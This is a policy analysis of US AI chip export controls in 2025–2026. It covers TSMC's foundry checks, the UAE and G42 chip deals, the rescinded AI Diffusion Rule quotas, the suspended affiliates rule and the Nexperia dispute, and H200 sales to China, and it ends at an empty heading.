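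BIS does have a reason to look at the designer rather than the chip, because experts can disagree about how to classify a chip even after taking it apart. In early 2026 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a processor from Enflame, a Chinese AI chip company, and at first listed it in a controlled category. After NBC News asked about the listing, TechInsights changed the category to "to be determined", then removed the listing from its website. TSMC said the chip did not meet the criteria for control, while TechInsights said its analysis was unfinished, according to World Journal's *代工中國AI晶片關鍵組件傳觸美出口管制紅線 台積電回應了*.

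TSMC responded immediately to the new rule, ordering a halt to affected work at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times). Chinese designers will generally have to use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until the rule took effect. If so, BIS has closed a valuable route that was still open two years after the Sophgo discovery.

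The restrictions also affect companies with no part in Chinese AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, says that TSMC also held shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. Companies use the 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about ten years old, to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. A source told Nikkei that the delays would hurt many startups in Asia. The extent of the delays is unclear, since The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the report did not say how many shipments TSMC had held or for how long.

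Israel has many chip designers, but it is outside the groups of countries whose designers can be authorized. An Israeli company with an advanced AI chip therefore needs approved status, or its foundry needs a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved. The original list of 33 approved designers included no Israeli company. Israel was also left out in 2025, but the exclusion matters more now that a clear license requirement backs the rule.

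INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, sees building an advanced factory in Israel as a way to secure long-term access to chips, but warns that a factory alone would not guarantee supplies in a crisis. Such a factory would probably not free Israeli designers from the US rule either, because it would almost certainly use American equipment.

BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so it could still make exceptions for ordinary chips or for designers in friendly countries.

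### What checks at the factory can catch

Foundries are a good place to look for disguised orders because Huawei can set up new front companies cheaply, but all of them need one of the few factories that can make advanced chips. Since the November rule, TSMC has checked customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe or the US.

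The checks are weaker against a company that hides its Chinese owners well. Designers headquartered in Taiwan can count as authorized, but some Taiwanese companies are secretly Chinese-owned. Taiwan was investigating 166 cases in September 2026 (Hale 2026, *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership*). A front company with a real office, plausible products and a Taiwanese owner on paper might pass TSMC's checks. The deception should become harder to sustain in 2027, when designers will need BIS's approval to keep their authorized status for more than 180 days.

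Checks at the factory cannot recover the dies that Huawei already has, so Huawei can keep building processors from them until its stock runs out. A year after the Sophgo discovery, TechInsights found TSMC-made dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This teardown is better evidence than an earlier Tom's Hardware report that the 910C had nothing to do with TSMC.

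After that, Huawei will depend mainly on production inside China, which the foundry rule can do little about because BIS can't expect SMIC to turn away Huawei's orders. Moolenaar argued in December 2025 that Huawei's flagship chip seemed to come from Taiwan and South Korea rather than China (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). If he is right, losing TSMC is a serious setback for Huawei, and how far it recovers will depend on the machines and parts that SMIC can get. Other Chinese designers that can no longer use TSMC will probably turn to SMIC as well. In the short run they would compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity, but their orders would also give SMIC more money to expand.

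## The United Arab Emirates: from chip quotas to negotiated access

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has cheap energy, open land and state investors eager to spend on AI, but it relies on the United States for advanced chips. It also has long-standing business ties with China. Since 2023 Washington has used three methods to decide how many chips the country may have: case-by-case licenses, quotas for most of the world, and a negotiated deal. Each time, US officials worried that computing power in Abu Dhabi, the capital, would end up serving Chinese companies.

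TSMC can refuse a suspicious order before it makes a chip, but an Emirati data center can take on new customers years after its chips arrive.

### Licenses in return for dropping Huawei

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed US licenses to sell its most advanced chips to some customers in the Middle East. The October 2023 rule extended the requirement to the UAE and Saudi Arabia as a whole.

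Much of the concern was about G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centers and works in areas such as space and genomics. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 under export restrictions.

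G42 sided with its American suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in late 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 then sold its shares in Chinese companies. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, G42's promise to drop Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

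The two companies also signed a security agreement, drafted in consultation with both governments. Smith said at the time that Microsoft could impose financial penalties if G42 broke its commitments, and could enforce them through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. In effect, Washington left part of the supervision of G42 to Microsoft. Microsoft's staff would be close enough to notice problems, but as G42's investor and supplier, the company stood to lose money if it reported a serious one.

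The bargain brought few chips to the UAE at first. Microsoft later said that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of 4,992, so if Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, its total was about 107 million TPP, or 6,800 H100s. G42 had given up Chinese suppliers and investments for a modest amount of computing power and the prospect of more, which suggests that the US had a strong bargaining position while nobody else could supply comparable chips.

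### The AI Diffusion Rule: quotas for most of the world

Case-by-case licensing left buyers unsure how many chips they could buy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced it with general limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said it wanted to spread AI through "secure ecosystems". Countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures would get the large groups of chips needed to train the most advanced models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The rule also restricted exports of some models' weights.

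The rule in effect sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, faced almost no limits. China, the other D:5 countries and Macau remained largely shut out. Everyone else was in the middle tier, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland. A buyer in a middle-tier country could get chips in four ways:

| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
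|---|---|---|
| Small order, no license | 26.9 million TPP per customer a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary license | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Trusted company approved for one country | Rising to about 5.1 billion TPP per company by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
| Trusted company from the US or a close ally | 7 percent of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company |

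The last column is each limit divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832. The small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP equals about 1,700 H100s, and the national cap of 790 million equals about 50,000. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

An Emirati university that wanted 1,000 H100s could buy them without a license, and they wouldn't count toward the national cap. A local startup that wanted 10,000 would need a license and would use up a fifth of the cap. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could put 70,000 in the UAE without using any of the cap, if BIS had approved it as a trusted operator. Such operators had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff screening, among other things. The American ones also had to keep at least half their computing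 power in the United States.

The rule therefore gave large American companies the easiest way to build in the Gulf. Its weak point was the small-order exemption. Thirty front companies that each bought 1,700 H100s in a year would together have 51,000, more than the three-year national cap.

Industry and allied governments protested the rule. Nvidia called it misguided. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't rely on American ones. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU by placing Germany and France in the top tier but not Poland or Portugal. The Commission's objection was hard to answer, because chips were hardly more likely to be smuggled from a Polish data center than from a German one.

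The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The worldwide license requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS applied it only to countries already covered and to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The formal repeal in November 2026 removed the small-order exemption and the trusted data center program, according to Holland & Knight.

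Nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked, because the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced them. They would at least have given the UAE a published limit and published security standards, while the deal that followed relied much more on private terms.

### The Abu Dhabi deal

President Trump visited the UAE two days after his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, and the two governments announced a 10-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts. The whole Middle East now has only about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

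G42 leads the project. The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt data center complex that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* gives the main terms:

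- The UAE could buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.
- G42 would get 20 percent of them, or up to 100,000 a year. The rest would go to American companies operating there.
- The UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and each side would match the other's contributions dollar for dollar.

The annual figure was ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule's national cap would have allowed over three years, and the chips in the deal were much more powerful. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because the old rule would have given trusted companies their own allowances. But an earlier proposal for the deal had been only 100,000 chips a year, and critics complained that the US had raised the number without asking for stronger security in return.

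The licenses came slowly. Nvidia's first, in October 2025, covered only chips for American operators in the UAE. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only data centers run by approved American companies would be eligible. Microsoft said it had received licenses in September 2025 for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s by total processing performance. Microsoft president Brad Smith said the company had to meet "very strict conditions" to get them.

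The requirement for an American operator ended in November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 itself, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. NDTV Profit reported that people familiar with the agreement would not tell Bloomberg what those requirements were. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, a GB300 has a TPP of at least 40,000, so G42's license alone covered at least 1.4 billion TPP, the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s. This was only about a third of the company's promised share for one year.

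It is unclear how many chips have arrived. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts could run about 1,400 racks, or 100,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was making "good progress", and G42 said work was going as planned, but neither gave a chip count. The firmest public figure is still Microsoft's from 2025. Adding up the licenses would overstate what the UAE has, because a license sets the maximum a company may import.

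### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, two months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for foreign customers. A package includes chips, servers, cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies must name the countries they want to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, investment and diplomacy.

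The program aims to get other countries to build on American technology and depend less on AI from US adversaries. This largely reverses the approach of the Diffusion Rule, which mainly sought to ration foreign demand. But the program does not waive export controls, so its exporters still need licenses wherever BIS requires them. The UAE deal was already under way when Trump signed the order, and was more a model for the program than a result of it.

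### July 2026: chips without licenses

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list made up mostly of close US allies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). No other Gulf state has this status. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their lists of sensitive goods.

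Being in the group does not by itself let a UAE company buy advanced chips freely. BIS kept the license requirement but exempted shipments if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which runs data centers.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

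MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, was not put on the list, but BIS said it would "favorably review" license applications for chips going to the fund. Other private companies can ask for approval. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider each company's record and ability to comply. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process undefined and warns that private companies may benefit little from the change in the near term.

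The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. To keep them, the companies must become "U.S. companies" or apply through the same process as everyone else. The rule doesn't define a US company, and June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, says it is unclear whether G42 would have to move its headquarters, accept an American parent or change its shareholders. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring. Core42 rents data center space in New York and Minneapolis, but that may not be enough to make it a US company.

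Under the old licenses, officials could ask before a sale how many chips G42 wanted and who would use them. The licenses were contentious partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the new arrangement would leave no room for debate within the administration. Suppliers tired of waiting may welcome the change, but officials in other departments lose a chance to object.

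BIS based the change partly on the UAE's efforts to enforce export controls, but it also cited Emirati help in the war with Iran that began in February 2026 and the country's investments in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to a $500 million deal in which an Abu Dhabi company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. The purchase doesn't prove that it did, but it makes the administration's judgment of G42 harder to trust.

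### What the November 2026 rule requires

According to Holland & Knight, the rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also created a new license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved organizations. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule names five countries with new license requirements, and the UAE isn't one of them.

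The July rule suggests an explanation. For the most powerful category of chips, BIS had kept enforcing in the UAE the worldwide license requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule. For the next category down, it wrote a separate UAE requirement into the regulations. Repealing the worldwide requirement would have left the UAE with no license requirement for the most powerful chips, because BIS had just taken the country off the list of those with missile concerns. BIS therefore probably needed new wording to keep the July arrangement. If so, most UAE buyers face the same requirement as before, and approved companies keep their exemption.

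The larger change for G42 is probably the new control on data centers. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, even an American-run one, that gives companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy without a license.

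G42's approval does not exempt it from this control. Under the July rule, approved companies must still obey the restrictions on particular uses and users in part 744 of the EAR, which include the data center control. G42 can therefore buy chips without a license for its own work or for an Emirati bank, but it can't use its approval to sell large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

### Saudi Arabia's narrower access

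Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, for chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. It also planned a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI, according to Qazinform's *U.S. approves AI chip exports to Saudi and UAE tech firms*. Saudi Arabia had just raised its pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion.

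Since then the UAE has moved ahead of Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's Humain still depends on a license that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE's G42 can buy without a license, at least until April 2027. Park points to the UAE's closer defense relationship with Washington and to the BIS export control officer stationed in the UAE. The UAE also reached its agreement six months before Saudi Arabia did. Ties with China don't clearly explain the difference, since Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but the Abu Dhabi state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China. Saudi Arabia may yet get similar treatment, but a large investment pledge and a promise to avoid Huawei have not been enough so far.

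### Do the deals give Washington more control?

Supporters argue that if the US refuses to sell, Huawei will take the customers. They say that filling Emirati data centers with American chips and cloud services can stop Chinese companies from setting the technical standards there. This was not a very convincing reason for a deal of this size in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. Huawei could not have supplied the UAE with 500,000 chips, and its chips were less powerful than Nvidia's. The argument is stronger for smaller projects, and it will become more convincing if China's chip production grows.

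The case for American leverage is stronger, because chips go out of date within a few years and the UAE will need new ones, as well as American software and models to run on them. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment to keep that supply. But American companies are also becoming dependent on the UAE. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large American cloud companies and the Gulf. He meant that cooperation would survive a change of power in Congress, but the same dependence would make it harder to cut G42 off, because OpenAI and Oracle would lose some of their computing power. Abu Dhabi's investments in American AI companies give the US government another reason to hesitate.

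Critics also worry that when Nvidia can't meet demand, sending chips to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for American data centers. BIS said the July rule would not compromise the expansion of data centers in the United States, but it gave no figures. The effect on American data centers may be smaller than it looks, since many American projects are short of electricity and the UAE has plenty. But US officials need Emirati cooperation to inspect a data center in Abu Dhabi, whereas an American company's chips in Virginia are under full US jurisdiction.

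The war with Iran has added a risk that the 2025 deal did little to address. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE the following month. According to Reuters, the UAE is now likely to replace the single campus with a network of sites around the country, some perhaps underground. A dispersed network should survive an attack better, but American inspectors would have more sites to visit.

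Public evidence on compliance is thin. Neither the US nor the UAE government has published an independent count of the chips or a list of who uses them. G42 has sold its Chinese holdings and pledged to stop using Huawei equipment, and BIS says its officer works closely with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion. Critics have mostly pointed to the UAE's ties with China and to gaps in the safeguards, rather than to a documented case of licensed chips leaving an Emirati data center. That is somewhat reassuring, but a Chinese customer renting computing power through another company is harder to detect than a missing server.

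The November rule should produce better information, because suppliers must now find out how a foreign data center checks its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers. If the data center refuses to answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. BIS can also ask G42 and Core42 for their records before it decides whether to extend their approvals beyond April 2027.

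## The affiliates rule and the trade truce: why pressure on Chinese firms was paused

G42 won access to American chips partly by selling its shares in Chinese companies. A foreign company owned by Chinese shareholders can't gain access that way. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to many such companies through the affiliates rule, then suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. BIS then added no names to the Entity List for more than a year and began to allow some direct chip sales to China. Its next major chip controls, in November 2026, applied mainly to data centers and factories in third countries.

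### Adding up the owners' shares

Before the affiliates rule, a listing covered the named company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to find and list those one by one. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its owners if listed companies hold 50 percent or more of it. BIS took this test from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

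The stakes of different listed companies count together. Suppose two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30 percent and 20 percent of a server company in Malaysia:

30% + 20% = 50%

The server company now counts as listed, although neither owner has a majority. If its owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply. The same test then applies to companies the server company owns. If it owns half of a distributor in Thailand, the distributor also counts as listed, even though the two Chinese companies' combined indirect share is only 25 percent.

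If one of the listed owners sold a single percentage point, their combined stake would drop to 49 percent and the rule would no longer cover the server company, even if they still chose its board. The National Law Review points out that the test depends on ownership, not control. BIS tried to limit this weakness by telling suppliers to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag.

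The headquarters test for AI chips already covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it probably wouldn't cover the Malaysian server company, which has no single Chinese parent. The affiliates rule also covered far more products. Many Entity List entries apply to everything subject to the EAR, so the rule could stop sales of machine parts or ordinary software as well as AI chips.

Under the affiliates rule, suppliers would have to investigate who owned their customers, because the government's public screening list would no longer name every restricted buyer. A supplier that sold to an affiliate without a license could be liable even if it didn't know about the affiliate's owners. If it knew that a listed company held a stake in a customer but not how large the stake was, it would have to find out, get a license or find an exception that applied.

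The affiliates rule would remove much of the protection that a seller now gets from a buyer's clean paperwork. But a Chinese company that hides behind a false local owner could still buy. BIS expected the main change to bring about 170 more license applications a year. That number is low for such a broad rule, probably because many suppliers would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply for a license they expected BIS to refuse.

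### Nexperia: a Dutch company with a listed owner

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips, not AI chips, that carmakers and electronics companies use in large numbers. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese technology company. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, citing a risk of diversion to China's military, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). The listing did not apply to Nexperia until September 29, 2025, when the affiliates rule extended it to Nexperia because Wingtech owned the whole company.

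Nexperia's managers had long worried about the company's Chinese ownership. Britain had forced it to give up a chip factory in Wales, and in late 2023 the managers asked the Dutch economics ministry to help it gain recognition as a Dutch company, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025). In June 2025 US officials told the Dutch that an exemption would almost certainly require a new chief executive, according to a Dutch court ruling reported by SemiMedia. Zhang Xuezheng, the chief executive, who had also founded Wingtech, declined to resign.

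On September 30, a day after the affiliates rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving parts of the company or dismissing executives without the government's permission. In a separate case that members of Nexperia's board had started, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

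The timing suggests that American pressure mattered. The Dutch government gave a different reason in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), saying that Zhang had improperly moved money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity and put Europe's chip supply at risk. The court also found grounds to doubt how he ran the company. These concerns may well have been genuine, but the affiliates rule gave the government a reason not to wait. The government acknowledged that it was also trying to get Nexperia exempted from the rule.

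China responded on October 4 by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished chips, according to Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*. Nexperia packages chips in Dongguan, China, and carmakers soon ran short of them. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, after China had begun allowing exports again.

Nexperia remains divided. In November 2026 its Dutch arm sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies for $2 billion, accusing them of building a separate supply chain in China. Court-appointed managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations and accept a minority stake in the rest, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That would also put Wingtech's stake in the non-Chinese business below the 50 percent threshold if the affiliates rule returns. Wingtech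 calls the plan an expropriation, and a court in Dongguan has barred several parties from selling or diluting Nexperia's shares.

Nexperia shows how far the effects of a rule aimed at Chinese firms can spread. The US put pressure on a Chinese owner, but much of the burden fell on the Dutch government and European carmakers, and the chips involved have little to do with AI. The pressure worked on the Dutch side of the company, which wanted to keep its American suppliers, but had little effect on the Chinese side, which could turn to Chinese courts and suppliers.

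### Rare earths and the Busan agreement

China could do far more damage by restricting mineral exports than by withholding one company's chips. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American companies need minerals like these for chips, satellites and weapons. China has also restricted rare earths, a group of metals that carmakers, chipmakers and defense companies rely on.

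Beijing had been adding to these restrictions for almost a year. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, it put export controls on seven rare earths. On October 9, ten days after the affiliates rule took effect, it announced much broader controls.

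Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year from November 10, and in return China agreed to delay the October 9 controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*. Fortune (2025) reported that China also agreed to drop investigations of American chip companies and to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports.

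China paused only some of its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, though the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organization, said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements remain, as does a ban on exports to American military users. Each government can therefore reinstate its suspended measures fairly quickly.

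In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months, until January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then moved the return of the affiliates rule to the same date. China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to January 27. The affiliates rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. Some large companies are already rewriting contracts to prepare. The National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool whether or not it returns on time.

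### A year without new listings

BIS also stopped adding companies to the Entity List, although the truce is not known to have required this. After additions in October 2025, it made none until November 23, 2026. In June 2026 Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the gap was already the longest in more than a decade.

In 2025 the government committee that decides which companies to blacklist approved listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 others, but the Commerce Department never published the decisions, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One source counted at least 75 Chinese organizations in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models among those awaiting listing. Others awaiting listing had supplied parts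 for Russian drones that came down in Poland.

Several people told Reuters that Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared an escalation with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the pause, but said it uses many tools every day against bad actors. China's foreign ministry used the report to repeat its complaint that Washington abuses the list, while the Global Times quoted an expert who called the restraint a positive signal.

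Delaying a listing can do harm because a listing also warns suppliers. An American parts maker may already be wary of DeepSeek, but it has no reason to recognize an obscure trading company that supplies drone makers. Luck compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole and said that American technology was probably reaching adversaries while no one was being added to the list. The harm is harder to judge for AI chips, since every buyer in China already needs a license for the advanced ones. It is probably greater for ordinary components and software, which many Chinese companies can buy freely until BIS lists them.

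### Selling H200s directly to China

In January 2026, BIS went beyond pausing new controls and loosened existing ones, adopting case-by-case review for sales of some advanced chips to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, with the same TPP as the H100 (about 15,800). AMD's rival MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900 based on its advertised speed.

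Besides the cap on shipments and the screening of remote users, the Bureau of Industry and Security set several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.
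- The exporter must list any remote users from China and several other countries, including Russia and Iran.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and its checks on customers.

Trump also tied the sales to a 25 percent fee for the US government, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips reexported from other countries and for Chinese companies' facilities abroad. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Hangzhou than for H200s at its subsidiary in Germany. BIS did not explain this difference, but it may have wanted every sale to pass through the United States, where officials can arrange the testing and collect the fee.

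Few chips seem to have gone to China this way. BIS granted licenses in May, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia said the licenses had attracted little interest, and by late November it had stopped selling H200s there. The conditions may have put buyers off, and the Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips. Permission to buy American chips did not restore China's earlier dependence on them. Eastland reported that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

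### Why act on intermediaries?

By late 2026, the United States had suspended one major rule on Chinese-owned firms and relaxed another, while preparing stricter rules for foundries and data centers in third countries. There are at least four explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Officials fear Chinese retaliation | Measures against Chinese firms stop when China restricts minerals, and resume if the truce ends |
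| A ban on direct sales already exists, so the remaining leaks are abroad | Rules for third countries begin before the truce and follow discoveries of diversion |
| Washington has more leverage over firms that need US technology | Officials act soonest against the most dependent firms, whatever the state of the truce |
| Officials want to help American companies | Controls loosen where those companies gain sales, and officials resist rules that would cost them customers |

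The pause fits the first explanation closely. BIS stopped adding names in the same month that China broadened its rare-earth controls, suspended the affiliates rule 11 days after the Busan meeting, and extended the suspension to the day the truce ends. Kessler's reported motive also supports this explanation. But Washington had already been regulating intermediaries for years. The headquarters test and the license requirement for the Gulf date from October 2023, and the foundry rule from January 2025. Fear of losing rare earths can explain why officials eased pressure on Chinese firms in late 2025, but they must have had another reason to start regulating third countries.

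The timing of the November 2026 remote access rule is also hard to explain if the administration cared only about avoiding Chinese anger. The rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, and the Commerce Department announced it only days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures.

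China nevertheless extended its suspension of the minerals ban on November 24, soon after the new rule and a day after BIS listed a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Beijing may be waiting until January to respond, but so far the new rule has harmed the United States less than the affiliates rule did. If that lasts, officials will have a good reason to prefer targeting intermediaries, even if retaliation was not their original concern.

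The second explanation better fits the timing of the earlier rules. The headquarters test and the foundry rule came after the China-wide license requirement of October 2022, and each addressed a particular leak abroad. But this explanation can't account for the pause, because the affiliates rule was also meant to stop leaks abroad. There was also still work to do in China. According to one of Reuters' sources, officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and BIS listed none of them.

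Leverage helps explain which companies Washington chose to pressure. TSMC halted shipments as soon as the November rule appeared, and G42 gave up Huawei equipment for the prospect of American chips. A Chinese company with domestic suppliers has much less reason to comply. But leverage changes slowly, so it explains less well when Washington acted. If officials had acted wherever they had leverage, they would have moved much sooner against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that depended on Nvidia. It had been under US investigation since 2024, but BIS did not list it until November 23, 2026.

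A commercial motive fits the H200 decision well, since Nvidia gained a market and the government expected a share of the money. It also fits the UAE deal. It doesn't fit the November rule, which restricts data centers that are among Nvidia's natural customers, or the continued presumption of denial for Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Those subsidiaries would probably have bought many more H200s than customers in China did.

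Domestic politics probably explains why BIS moved so fast in November 2026 after a slow year, something none of the four explains. The National Law Review attributes the "nearly immediate rules" to the allegations about Megaspeed and the scandal over Nvidia's ties to it. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and lawmakers of both parties were demanding action. Eastland reported that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council had directed the Commerce Department to issue the remote access rule.

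Bessent had announced the extension of the truce in September, and on November 13 he publicly complained that the Commerce Department had still not listed Megaspeed. He evidently thought Washington could punish an intermediary without giving up the truce. His complaint is the best evidence that the administration saw intermediaries as a safer target than large companies in China, though remarks by one official under political pressure don't prove it.

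### Chinese firms still under pressure

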